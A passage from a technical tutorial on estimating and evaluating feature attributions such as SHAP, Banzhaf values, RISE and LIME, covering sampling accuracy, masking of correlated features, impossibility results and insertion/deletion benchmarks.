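| Every size from 0 to 20 equally likely | 10.5 | 7.6 |

Stored RISE masks are thus nearly useless for SHAP. To reach the same precision, we would need about 2,800 times as many of them for SHAP as for the Banzhaf value. SHAP gives much of its weight to very small and very large coalitions, which coin tosses almost never produce, and the rare one that appears dominates the average. Sampling sizes evenly is much safer, since it raises the number of masks needed for the Banzhaf value by less than a factor of three. It is probably the better choice for comparing several weightings. *One Sample Fits All* (Li, 2024) optimises the choice of sizes for use across all such weightings.

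Even with well-chosen sizes, the formula is noisy because it averages values of v instead of differences. In the constant game every marginal contribution is exactly 0, yet the estimates vary. Subtracting a good guess of v before averaging removes much of this noise. For feature 1's Banzhaf value in the running example, with coin-toss masks, the effect is large:

| What we average | Standard deviation per mask | Standard error after 4,000 masks |
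|---|---|---|
| v | 4.41 | 0.07 |
| v minus its mean | 2.32 | 0.04 |
| v minus the best linear fit | 0.87 | 0.01 |

Witter and colleagues propose regression-adjusted sampling, which automates the method in the last row of the table. It fits a simple model f to some of the coalition values, computes f's own scores exactly, estimates the scores of the remainder v − f from other coalitions, and adds the two sets of scores. It then swaps the roles of the coalitions, so that each is used for both fitting and estimation without biasing the result. The function f can be linear or a set of decision trees. Because f has to be learned from the same limited number of model calls, the gains are smaller than in the table when there are few samples.

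### Measured accuracy

Witter and colleagues compared estimators of SHAP values on eight datasets for which they could compute the true values. Each estimator had 40 evaluations per feature. The error is the squared distance between the vectors of estimated and true values, divided by the squared length of the true vector.

| Estimator | Mean relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Random orders | 0.00148 |
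| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 |
| Regression-adjusted, linear | 0.00054 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 |
| Regression-adjusted, trees | 0.00014 |

An error of 0.00088 means that the estimate is off by about 3 per cent of the length of the score vector, which is good enough for most purposes. On the larger datasets the explained model was a random forest, which suits a tree-based estimator. But the tree-based estimator also beat Leverage SHAP on three of the four smaller datasets, where the explained model was a neural network. With few samples, it does worse than KernelSHAP.

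The choice of estimator matters much more for other weightings. On datasets with at least 30 features, Li's method had an error of about 0.05 for the Banzhaf value, compared with 0.00015 for linear regression adjustment.

Scores are much less accurate with fewer model calls. Musco and Witter used 10 evaluations per feature, and on a crime dataset with 101 features the errors were 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version in the SHAP package and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. These errors correspond to scores that are off by 34, 15 and 12 per cent. The optimised version avoids repeated coalitions and evaluates each coalition together with its complement, the set of features it leaves out. This pairing is the counterpart of reversing a feature order, and it cut Leverage SHAP's error to a quarter or less.

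Delaunay also measured how quickly word rankings for a decision model stabilize as the number of coalitions increases. The table gives the mean rank correlations between each method's rankings from 128, 256 and 512 coalitions and its ranking from 1,024, for ten texts (five pairs of sentences to compare and five descriptions of emergency patients).

| Method and type of question | 128 | 256 | 512 |
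|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, multiple choice | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP, multiple choice | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| LIME, yes or no | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| KernelSHAP, yes or no | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

At 512 coalitions, the top fifth of the words overlapped with the reference by only 77 to 84 per cent. A list of the most important words computed with a typical number of model calls may therefore include several that would not appear in the list from another run.

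Each reference is an estimate from the same method, so the figures measure each method's consistency. They can't show whether KernelSHAP or LIME is closer to its exact scores, and ten texts are too few to settle small differences. Noise in the reference also lowers the correlations. If the samples were independent and the noise variance were inversely proportional to the number of coalitions, the KernelSHAP figures would suggest a correlation of about 0.9 between the 512-coalition ranking and the exact one.

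### Regression with interactions

If interactions cause most of the error, the regression can include them. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds products of the on-off variables to KernelSHAP's linear model. After the fit, it divides each product's coefficient equally among the product's features, as SHAP does with dividends, and adds the shares to those features' own coefficients.

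Adding only pairs of features is unnecessary, because PolySHAP's main theorem shows that KernelSHAP with paired coalitions gives exactly the same scores as the version with all pairs of features, provided there are enough samples to fit the larger model. This result is the regression counterpart of the cancellation we saw with reversed orders, and it explains why pairing coalitions helps so much.

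Real gains therefore start with interactions of three features. Across 15 test games, the three-feature version was the most accurate on several tabular datasets with 8 to 30 features, but improvements were modest with 60 or more. The obstacle is that the number of triples grows from 1,140 with 20 features to 166,650 with 101, far more than the 20,000 evaluations the experiments allowed.

All these methods choose their coalitions by size alone, before evaluating any of them. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead uses the values observed so far to decide which coalition to evaluate next. This takes extra computation, which makes most sense when a single evaluation already requires a great deal, as when it involves retraining.

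### Models trained to output Shapley values

When there are many predictions to explain, we can do most of the computation in advance. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert, 2021) trains a second network, the explainer, to minimise KernelSHAP's weighted squared error over many inputs and random coalitions. Training doesn't require correct SHAP values. The trained explainer produces all the scores for a new input in one pass.

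The explainer's raw outputs may not add up to the correct total. According to *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023), FastSHAP either corrects the outputs afterwards or penalises any difference from that total during training.

ShapPFN builds the scores into the predictor. In *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, Sena and Azevedo (2026) train it on synthetic tables to predict a base value plus one contribution per feature, with an extra loss that pushes the contributions towards SHAP values. On 14 datasets, its scores matched KernelSHAP's with an average R² of 0.963. Explaining 50 rows took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 610 seconds for KernelSHAP.

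The comparison covers only datasets with few features, because KernelSHAP was too slow on the rest. We therefore don't know how accurate the scores are on datasets with many features, where the speed would help most. ShapPFN explains only its own predictions. A user who wants to explain an existing model would need something like FastSHAP, and would have to check the explainer against a slower estimator on a sample of inputs, especially unusual ones.

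### How much a masked query can reveal

No estimator can extract more information than the model's outputs contain. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, treat an explanation as a message sent over a noisy channel and each masked query as one use of the channel. If exactly k of d features matter, identifying them takes log₂ C(d, k) bits. If the user needs more bits per query than a query can carry, the probability of an error approaches 1 as the problem grows, whatever the algorithm.

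Dividing an image into finer regions increases the minimum number of queries. Identifying 5 of 60 superpixels takes 22.4 bits of information, and identifying 5 of 196 patches takes 31.1. If each query supplied 0.05 bits, the minimum would rise from about 450 queries to about 620. In Karakaya and Ercetin's experiments, regressions like those in LIME and KernelSHAP failed at some query budgets where an ideal decoder could have succeeded.

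The theorem is about identifying the exact set of important features, which is a stricter goal than getting most scores roughly right. Applying it to a real model also requires an assumption about noise. Karakaya and Ercetin treat the part of the output that a linear model can't fit as Gaussian noise, which they describe as a worst case. The true capacity may be higher, so a budget below the calculated limit may still be enough.

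### Deciding when to stop

No fixed number of coalitions suits every model, but repeated runs show whether a budget was large enough:

1. Run the estimator at least five times, with a new random seed each time. If the masking samples background rows, draw new ones too.
2. For each feature, report the mean score and its standard error, which is the standard deviation between runs divided by the square root of the number of runs.
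3. Find the comparison that matters, such as the gap between the fifth and sixth features in a top-five list, and compute it within each run. With five runs, the mean gap should be about three times its standard error before we trust the order.
4. If it is smaller, increase the budget or report the features as tied.

Suppose the gap between two features' attributions in five runs is 0.05, 0.01, 0.04, −0.01 and 0.03. The mean gap is 0.024 and its standard error is 0.011, so the order of the two features is still uncertain, although the gap is positive in four of the five runs.

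Another check is whether the SHAP values add up to v(D) − v(none), as they should. Random orders, KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP force this total, so a correct sum from them is not evidence of accuracy. The check is useful when we estimate each feature from its own random coalitions, or when a learned explainer leaves its outputs uncorrected. A gap between the sum and v(D) − v(none) that is much larger than the spread between runs points to a bias or a bug. Individual values can still be wrong when the total is correct. For example, the values from a version of ShapPFN trained without the extra loss still added up by design, but their R² against KernelSHAP was only 0.179.

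RISE scores have no known total to check against, but we can measure their noise without extra model calls by adding an imaginary unit. We toss one extra coin per mask for this unit, without letting the result affect the model's input, and compute its debiased score like any other. Its true score is 0, so its scores across several runs show how large a score noise alone can produce.

Rerunning an estimator with new random seeds reveals only sampling noise. Other errors are the same in every run, such as shrinkage from LIME's ridge penalty, the nonzero scores that null features get under its default kernel, and the effect of an unsuitable baseline. Scores from different runs can therefore agree closely and still be wrong.

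## Choosing a weighting and checking the result

Each weighting answers a different question about a feature or group, so the user's question should decide which one to compute.

| Question | Weighting | For one prediction | For a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it enough by itself? | pure effect | joint PDP, minus the mean prediction | pure effect on risk |
| Would losing it matter? | full effect | Patch-Occlusion, PredDiff | permutation importance, conditional importance |
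| What is its share of the whole output? | Shapley | SHAP | SAGE |
| How much does it matter when only part of the input is available? | Banzhaf | debiased RISE | Banzhaf value of risk |

If a clinic uses the hospital model from the first section but knows only a new patient's age and kidney function, it needs the pure effect of that pair. A hospital that wants to stop ordering a blood test needs the full effect of all the columns the test fills in, computed jointly. A doctor who has to explain a patient's extra 18 percentage points of risk needs SHAP, because its scores add up to 18. If records often arrive with fields missing at random, the closest match is a p-weighted Banzhaf value, with p set to the share of fields usually present.

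Some questions don't fit any row. A loan applicant who asks what to change wants to know about specific new values, and the lender can run the model on them.

Besides the weighting, the practitioners' guide by Fumagalli and colleagues lists three choices: whether to explain one prediction or the whole dataset, whether to consider single features, groups or interactions, and how closely the masking should follow the data. For the blood test, the output should be the loss over a dataset, since the decision affects every patient and the hospital risks losing accuracy. The variance of the prediction would suit someone who wants to know what drives the risk scores, whether or not the scores are accurate.

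The pure and full effects need few coalition values, so it is worth computing both even if the final report will show only SHAP.

### Masking correlated features

Fumagalli and colleagues tested the effect of correlation on the model

F = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

at the point (1, 1, 1, 1), with an unused fourth feature. All features are standard normal, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, set to 0, 0.5 or 0.9. They fitted a model with the correct terms to noisy data and plotted the average scores. For F itself we can work out the scores exactly. Each cell below lists features 1, 3 and 4, and feature 2 always scores the same as feature 1.

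| Masking | ρ | Pure effect | SHAP | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 2, 2, 0 | 2.83, 2.33, 0 | 4, 3, 0 |
| Baseline at the mean | 0.5 or 0.9 | 2, 2, 0 | 2.83, 2.33, 0 | 4, 3, 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 2, 2.5, 0 | 2.58, 2.33, 0 | 4, 3, 0 |
| Marginal | 0.9 | 2, 2.9, 0 | 2.38, 2.33, 0 | 4, 3, 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 4.5, 4.5, 3.5 | 2.16, 2.01, 1.18 | 1, 0.75, 0 |
| Conditional | 0.9 | 6.5, 6.5, 6.37 | 1.81, 1.79, 1.68 | 0.14, 0.11, 0 |

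Under marginal masking, features that are off still correlate with each other, so at ρ = 0.9 the product x₁x₂ averages 0.9 when both features are off. Switching on feature 3 then adds 0.9 through the x₁x₂x₃ term, which raises feature 3's pure effect from 2 to 2.9.

Conditional masking changes far more. At ρ = 0.9, the unused feature x₄ has nearly the same pure effect as the features the model uses, because learning that x₄ = 1 raises the expected output from 0.9 to 7.27.

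Researchers often describe the dispute from the SHAP section, over whether an unused feature should get credit, as a choice between fidelity to the model and fidelity to the data. Enouen and Liu favour fidelity to the data, arguing that baseline and marginal masking overemphasise the model's algebra relative to the data's statistical structure. The better choice seems to depend on the use. Someone who will change inputs, or debug the code that produces them, needs to know what F does with each input, while the conditional version is needed for deciding which measurements carry the same information.

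The full effect with conditional masking is a partial compromise. It uses only realistic inputs and still gives the unused feature exactly 0, because the other features determine the output. PredDiff computes it for one prediction. Conditional feature importance computes it for the loss by replacing a column with values drawn from its distribution given the other columns, instead of shuffling it across all rows.

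Suppose the target y and the model F both equal x₁, and an unused feature x₂ has correlation ρ with x₁. Under squared loss, ordinary permutation importance gives feature 1 a score of 2, whatever the correlation. Conditional importance gives it 2(1 − ρ²), which is 1.5 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.38 at ρ = 0.9. A low conditional score can therefore mean either that the model ignores the column or that the other columns nearly determine it, and ordinary permutation importance can distinguish these cases.

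For images, the fill determines how realistic the masked input is. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) replaced random superpixels and tracked the model's confidence in the original class. The type of fill affected confidence more than the number or shape of the superpixels or the choice of model. Inpainting with a diffusion model kept confidence highest, while pasting in pieces of other training images lowered it steeply. A ResNet50 trained with heavy data augmentation stayed confident when flat colour covered much of the image, but a standard ResNet50 did not, so we can't tell how a model will respond to a masked image just by looking at the image. High confidence can also be misleading, because an inpainting model given a dog's body may restore the ear that was masked.

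Conditional distributions are hard to estimate, so it helps to know beforehand whether dependence matters. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) offer a check that needs only partial dependence curves. They add up the centred curves to predict the model's output, then fit a coefficient to each curve and see whether the prediction improves on held-out data. If the features are independent, the best coefficients are all 1, so refitting should not improve the prediction. On synthetic data with independent features, the improvement was within 0.4 per cent of zero for three of four model types. At a correlation of 0.85, it ranged from 4 per cent for a random forest to 59 per cent for a neural network. The improvement can reveal dependence, but its size isn't comparable between model types.

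### Using disagreement as a diagnostic

When two methods disagree, the difference often reflects something about the model or the data. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge et al., 2026) defines disagreement between explanations of the same output and the same kind of unit, which can therefore differ only in masking and weighting. It proves that pure, partial and full effects with the same masking differ only through interactions, as the dividend formula implies.

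To find the source of a disagreement, change one thing at a time:

- Run the same method again with a new random seed. Any difference is sampling noise.
- Keep the masking and the output, and compare pure with full effects. A difference beyond the noise comes from interactions.
- Keep the weighting and the output, and compare marginal with conditional masking. A difference comes from dependence between features, provided the estimate of the conditional distribution is good.

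Comparing one package's SHAP values with another's LIME scores usually changes all of these at once, so the result is hard to interpret. Agreement is also limited evidence, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

Averaging explanations that disagree but share a value function gives another attribution, whose weights are the average of the original weights. For feature 1 in the running example, the pure effect is 1 and the full effect is 3. Their average, 2, measures neither effect. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues combined ten attribution methods for image classifiers. They masked the highest-ranked patches and scored the result, where lower is better. On ImageNet, the best single method scored 0.34 and the simple average 0.37. Voting rules scored 0.30 to 0.32, but only after the team had selected explanations that fitted the rules' statistical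 assumptions.

### Splitting the data until the methods agree

Herbinger and colleagues' method, GRANITE, looks for regions of the data where the explanations coincide. In their example the model is 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄, and x₂ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The pure effect of x₁ is 0, because its positive and negative slopes cancel, while its full effect is 3x₁x₂. If we split the data by x₂, both effects are 3x₁ where x₂ = 1 and −3x₁ where x₂ = −1.

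With marginal masking, the search works as follows:

1. Take a sample of rows, 1,000 in the experiments. For each feature, run the model on every combination of one row's value for that feature and another row's values for the rest.
2. Try up to 40 cut points per feature. For each cut, recompute the pure and full effects inside the two halves, using only the rows in each half, and add up the differences between them. The stored outputs are enough for this.
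3. Keep the cut that leaves the least disagreement, and repeat within each half until the tree reaches its maximum depth or the regions become too small.
4. Undo any cuts that helped too little.

On hourly bicycle-rental data, the first splits for the prediction separated working days from other days and then divided the hours. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so a single curve for the hour fits neither kind of day. The table gives the disagreement remaining on test data for a gradient-boosting model, as a percentage of the disagreement before any split.

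| Comparison | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE against PDP | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| Permutation importance against pure effect on risk | 42 | 16 | 6 |
| Conditional against marginal dependence plots | 36 | 16 | 11 |
| Conditional against ordinary permutation importance | 26 | 6 | 3 |

A tree of depth 3 has at most eight regions, few enough to read. Neural networks and random forests gave similar figures.

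The bicycle data suits the method because working days and other days differ abruptly. Herbinger and colleagues warn that the method may need many regions when effects vary smoothly. Step 1 produces a million outputs per feature for 1,000 rows, and memory use grows with the square of the number of rows.

Splitting also changes what the scores explain. Masking inside a region uses only that region's rows, so each score measures a departure from the regional average. In the toy example, x₂ is constant within each region and scores 0, although it determines the sign of feature 1's effect. A reader who sees only the regional scores would miss this, so the explanation should include the rules that define the regions. Some of the reduction may also come from features varying less within a region, which shrinks the effects themselves.

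### Comparing the model with an additive one

If interactions are strong everywhere, no weighting will produce a satisfactory list of single-feature scores. The additive-model test from the SHAP section, which Enouen and Liu ran on three datasets, shows how serious the problem is.

| Data and measure | Original model | Additive model | Additive model with some interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals, error | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
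| Tree species by plot, accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species in photographs, accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

The purely additive model fails on all three datasets. On the two tabular datasets, adding a few low-order interactions closes the gap, so a user could explain the model with SHAP values plus the main interactions, or use the smaller model instead. For the photographs, the model in the last column allows interactions within blocks of three by three patches, but the gap stays large. The remaining gap probably comes from evidence spread over distant parts of the image or from interactions among many patches.

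Equal accuracy doesn't prove that two models make predictions the same way. They may be right on different cases, or rely on different columns that carry the same information. Fitting the additive model to the original model's predictions, an alternative Enouen and Liu mention, tests more directly whether an additive description is adequate.

### Impossibility results and replies

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a harsher limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. A user who sees only the attribution at one input can't be sure of beating random guessing about how the model behaves near that input. The theorem covers methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, that are complete (also called efficient) and linear, meaning that in a sum of one-feature functions each feature gets the score it would get alone. It assumes that the baseline reaches beyond the neighbourhood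 of the input and that the class of possible models is rich, as neural networks are.

A feature's score doesn't show whether raising the feature would raise or lower the model's output, and changing the weighting can't fix this. Suppose two models each have one feature, x, and we explain them at x = 1 with a baseline of 0. The first is f(x) = x. The second also starts at 0, rises with slope 3 up to x = 0.5 and then falls with slope −1, so it also equals 1 at x = 1. The feature scores 1 in both models, but raising x from 1 increases the first model's output and lowers the second's. A single feature can only join the empty coalition, so occlusion, SHAP and every other weighting give the same score. They all use v, which compares the output at the input with the output at the baseline and doesn't measure the slope.

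This matters when users infer more from a score than it supports. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a clinical-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. They show that a zero score doesn't imply this in general, and that a positive score doesn't mean that raising the feature raises the output. They recommend querying the model directly. In the example, running both models at 0.9 and 1.1 answers the question in four calls.

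Enouen and Liu reply that SHAP can settle such questions if the models have no feature interactions (see the SHAP section). Although the one-feature example has no interactions, it is compatible with this result if the user sees SHAP values at many inputs. At x = 0.9 and x = 1.1, the first model's scores are 0.9 and 1.1, and the second's are 1.1 and 0.9. A plot of SHAP values against feature values can therefore show differences between models that are not visible in a single explanation.

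The theorem also concerns the worst case over all models in a class, so complete and linear methods may do better on a particular trained model. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with experiments on eight datasets, where these methods also failed at such tasks. Their result doesn't apply to using SHAP to divide up a prediction among features, because that task isn't about the prediction's slope.

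*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear. If two columns are nearly identical, one training run may rely on the first and the next run on the second. A faithful ranking then changes between runs, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong for at least one of the models. Reporting the two columns as tied, or scoring them as a group, leaves the ranking incomplete but avoids placing one above the other when their order depends on the training run.

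### Insertion and deletion scores

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a complex model, so many papers compare methods by insertion and deletion. Insertion starts from a fully masked input and switches features on, highest-scoring first, while deletion starts from the complete input and switches them off in the same order. If the explanation is good, the output should rise quickly under insertion and fall quickly under deletion. Sarpong and Commey point out that neither test needs human annotation.

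Both scores average v along one chain of coalitions. With 49 cells, a chain contains 50 of about 563 trillion coalitions. Both scores depend only on the order of the features, not on the size of each feature's score. Raw RISE and SHAP rank the features of the running example in the same order, so they get the same results, even though raw RISE gives the null feature a score of 1.88.

The two tests can also contradict each other. Suppose a model outputs 1 if feature 1 or feature 2 is on, plus 0.6 if feature 3 is on. There are three essentially different orders:

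| Order | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0 |

The feature order that scores best on insertion scores worst on deletion. No method that treats features 1 and 2 alike can produce this order, because those two features get equal scores and feature 3 can't rank between them.

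*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that a method that zeroes features should in theory be the upper bound on these tests, because it measures the same thing. This can fail when features interact. If feature 3 is worth 0.4 instead of 0.6, ranking by full effects gives a deletion score of 0.85, while ranking by SHAP gives 0.80 (lower is better).

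The masking affects the result even more directly. Blücher and colleagues ranked standard attribution methods under 40 masking set-ups. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the most important features first, and 23 when they removed the least important first, which visits the same coalitions as insertion. An author could therefore pick a set-up that favours almost any method.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) proves that the problem arises even for linear models. If the fill is zero, removing a feature changes the output by its weight times its value, and Occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients are optimal for deletion. If the fill adds uniform noise to the feature instead, the average change depends only on the weight, and plain gradients are optimal. In tests on an image classifier, the insertion rankings varied less with the fill than the deletion rankings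 did. But 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far outside the model's normal range, so the test may mostly reward getting out of that range quickly.

Blücher and colleagues propose using insertion minus deletion (the last column of the table), which reduced the number of rankings from 23 and 17 to 7. Picard and colleagues tried more methods and fills and still found some instability.

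The combined score also has a built-in preference. Let p(i) be feature i's position in the order. A pair's dividend enters the insertion chain when its later member arrives and leaves the deletion chain when its earlier member goes. Subtracting one count from the other gives d + 1 − p(i) − p(j), which divides evenly between the two features. If no interaction involves more than two features, the combined score is therefore

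Σ φ(i) · (d + 1 − 2p(i)) / (d + 1),

where φ(i) is the SHAP value under the same masking. Ranking by SHAP value maximises this sum, so SHAP can't lose. In larger interactions only the first and last members in the order count, and the guarantee disappears.

This may explain part of Blücher and colleagues' benchmark results. Shapley values scored 0.47 with matching masking and still scored 0.40 with the worst mismatched fill. PredDiff, a full effect, scored 0.33, and ArchAttribute, a pure effect, scored 0.25. These numbers are good evidence that Shapley values order image regions well for this test, but they don't show that Shapley values are the best choice for every user's question.

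Anyone who reports insertion or deletion scores should state the fill, try several fills, and include a random order for comparison. Running the model on the fully masked input is also a useful check. Picard and colleagues found that their classifier confidently predicted some class for most fully masked images, which means the "empty" coalition was not a neutral baseline.

### Retraining and other tests

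Some evaluations retrain the model so that masked inputs are no longer unfamiliar. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) deletes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, trains a new model and treats a large loss of accuracy as a sign of a good explanation. Many popular methods did worse than random on this test. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute much of this poor performance to negative scores. A feature that two classes share can get a negative score for one of them, so it is not deleted, and the new model learns to recognise the class from it.

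Their alternative keeps the top-ranked features and fine-tunes only the model's final layer, which can be about 100 times faster than full retraining. On small datasets, it ranked integrated gradients above plain gradients. Cai and colleagues treat this as evidence for the test because theory predicts that ranking, but their reasoning is partly circular if the test is then used to decide which method is best. The test did not always favour integrated gradients, which did little better than random on one transformer model.

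Selbæk and Hammer test how well an explanation can rebuild the model's predictions. They turn each method's output into one curve per feature, add up the curves and measure how well the sum predicts the model's output on new data. On 13 real datasets, the average R² was 0.80 for SHAP, 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.54 for LIME. On synthetic data with independent features, partial dependence scored slightly higher than SHAP, as theory requires, because the sum of its curves is then the best additive approximation of the model. The ranking of the methods depends on the data. Describing interactions can't raise an explanation's score, and LIME scores low partly because its ridge penalty shrinks its coefficients.

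They also tested the metrics themselves by damaging explanations on purpose and checking which metrics rated the damaged versions worse. Their own score rated the intact explanation better 97 per cent of the time, and faithfulness correlation, which compares scores with output changes for random subsets, did so 98 per cent of the time. Infidelity, another established metric, usually gave a better rating to an explanation whose curve values they had shuffled. Complexity and sparseness, which reward concentrated scores, rated the damaged version better about two times in three. Anyone can run a similar check before trusting a metric by shuffling the scores among the features and seeing whether the metric's rating gets worse.
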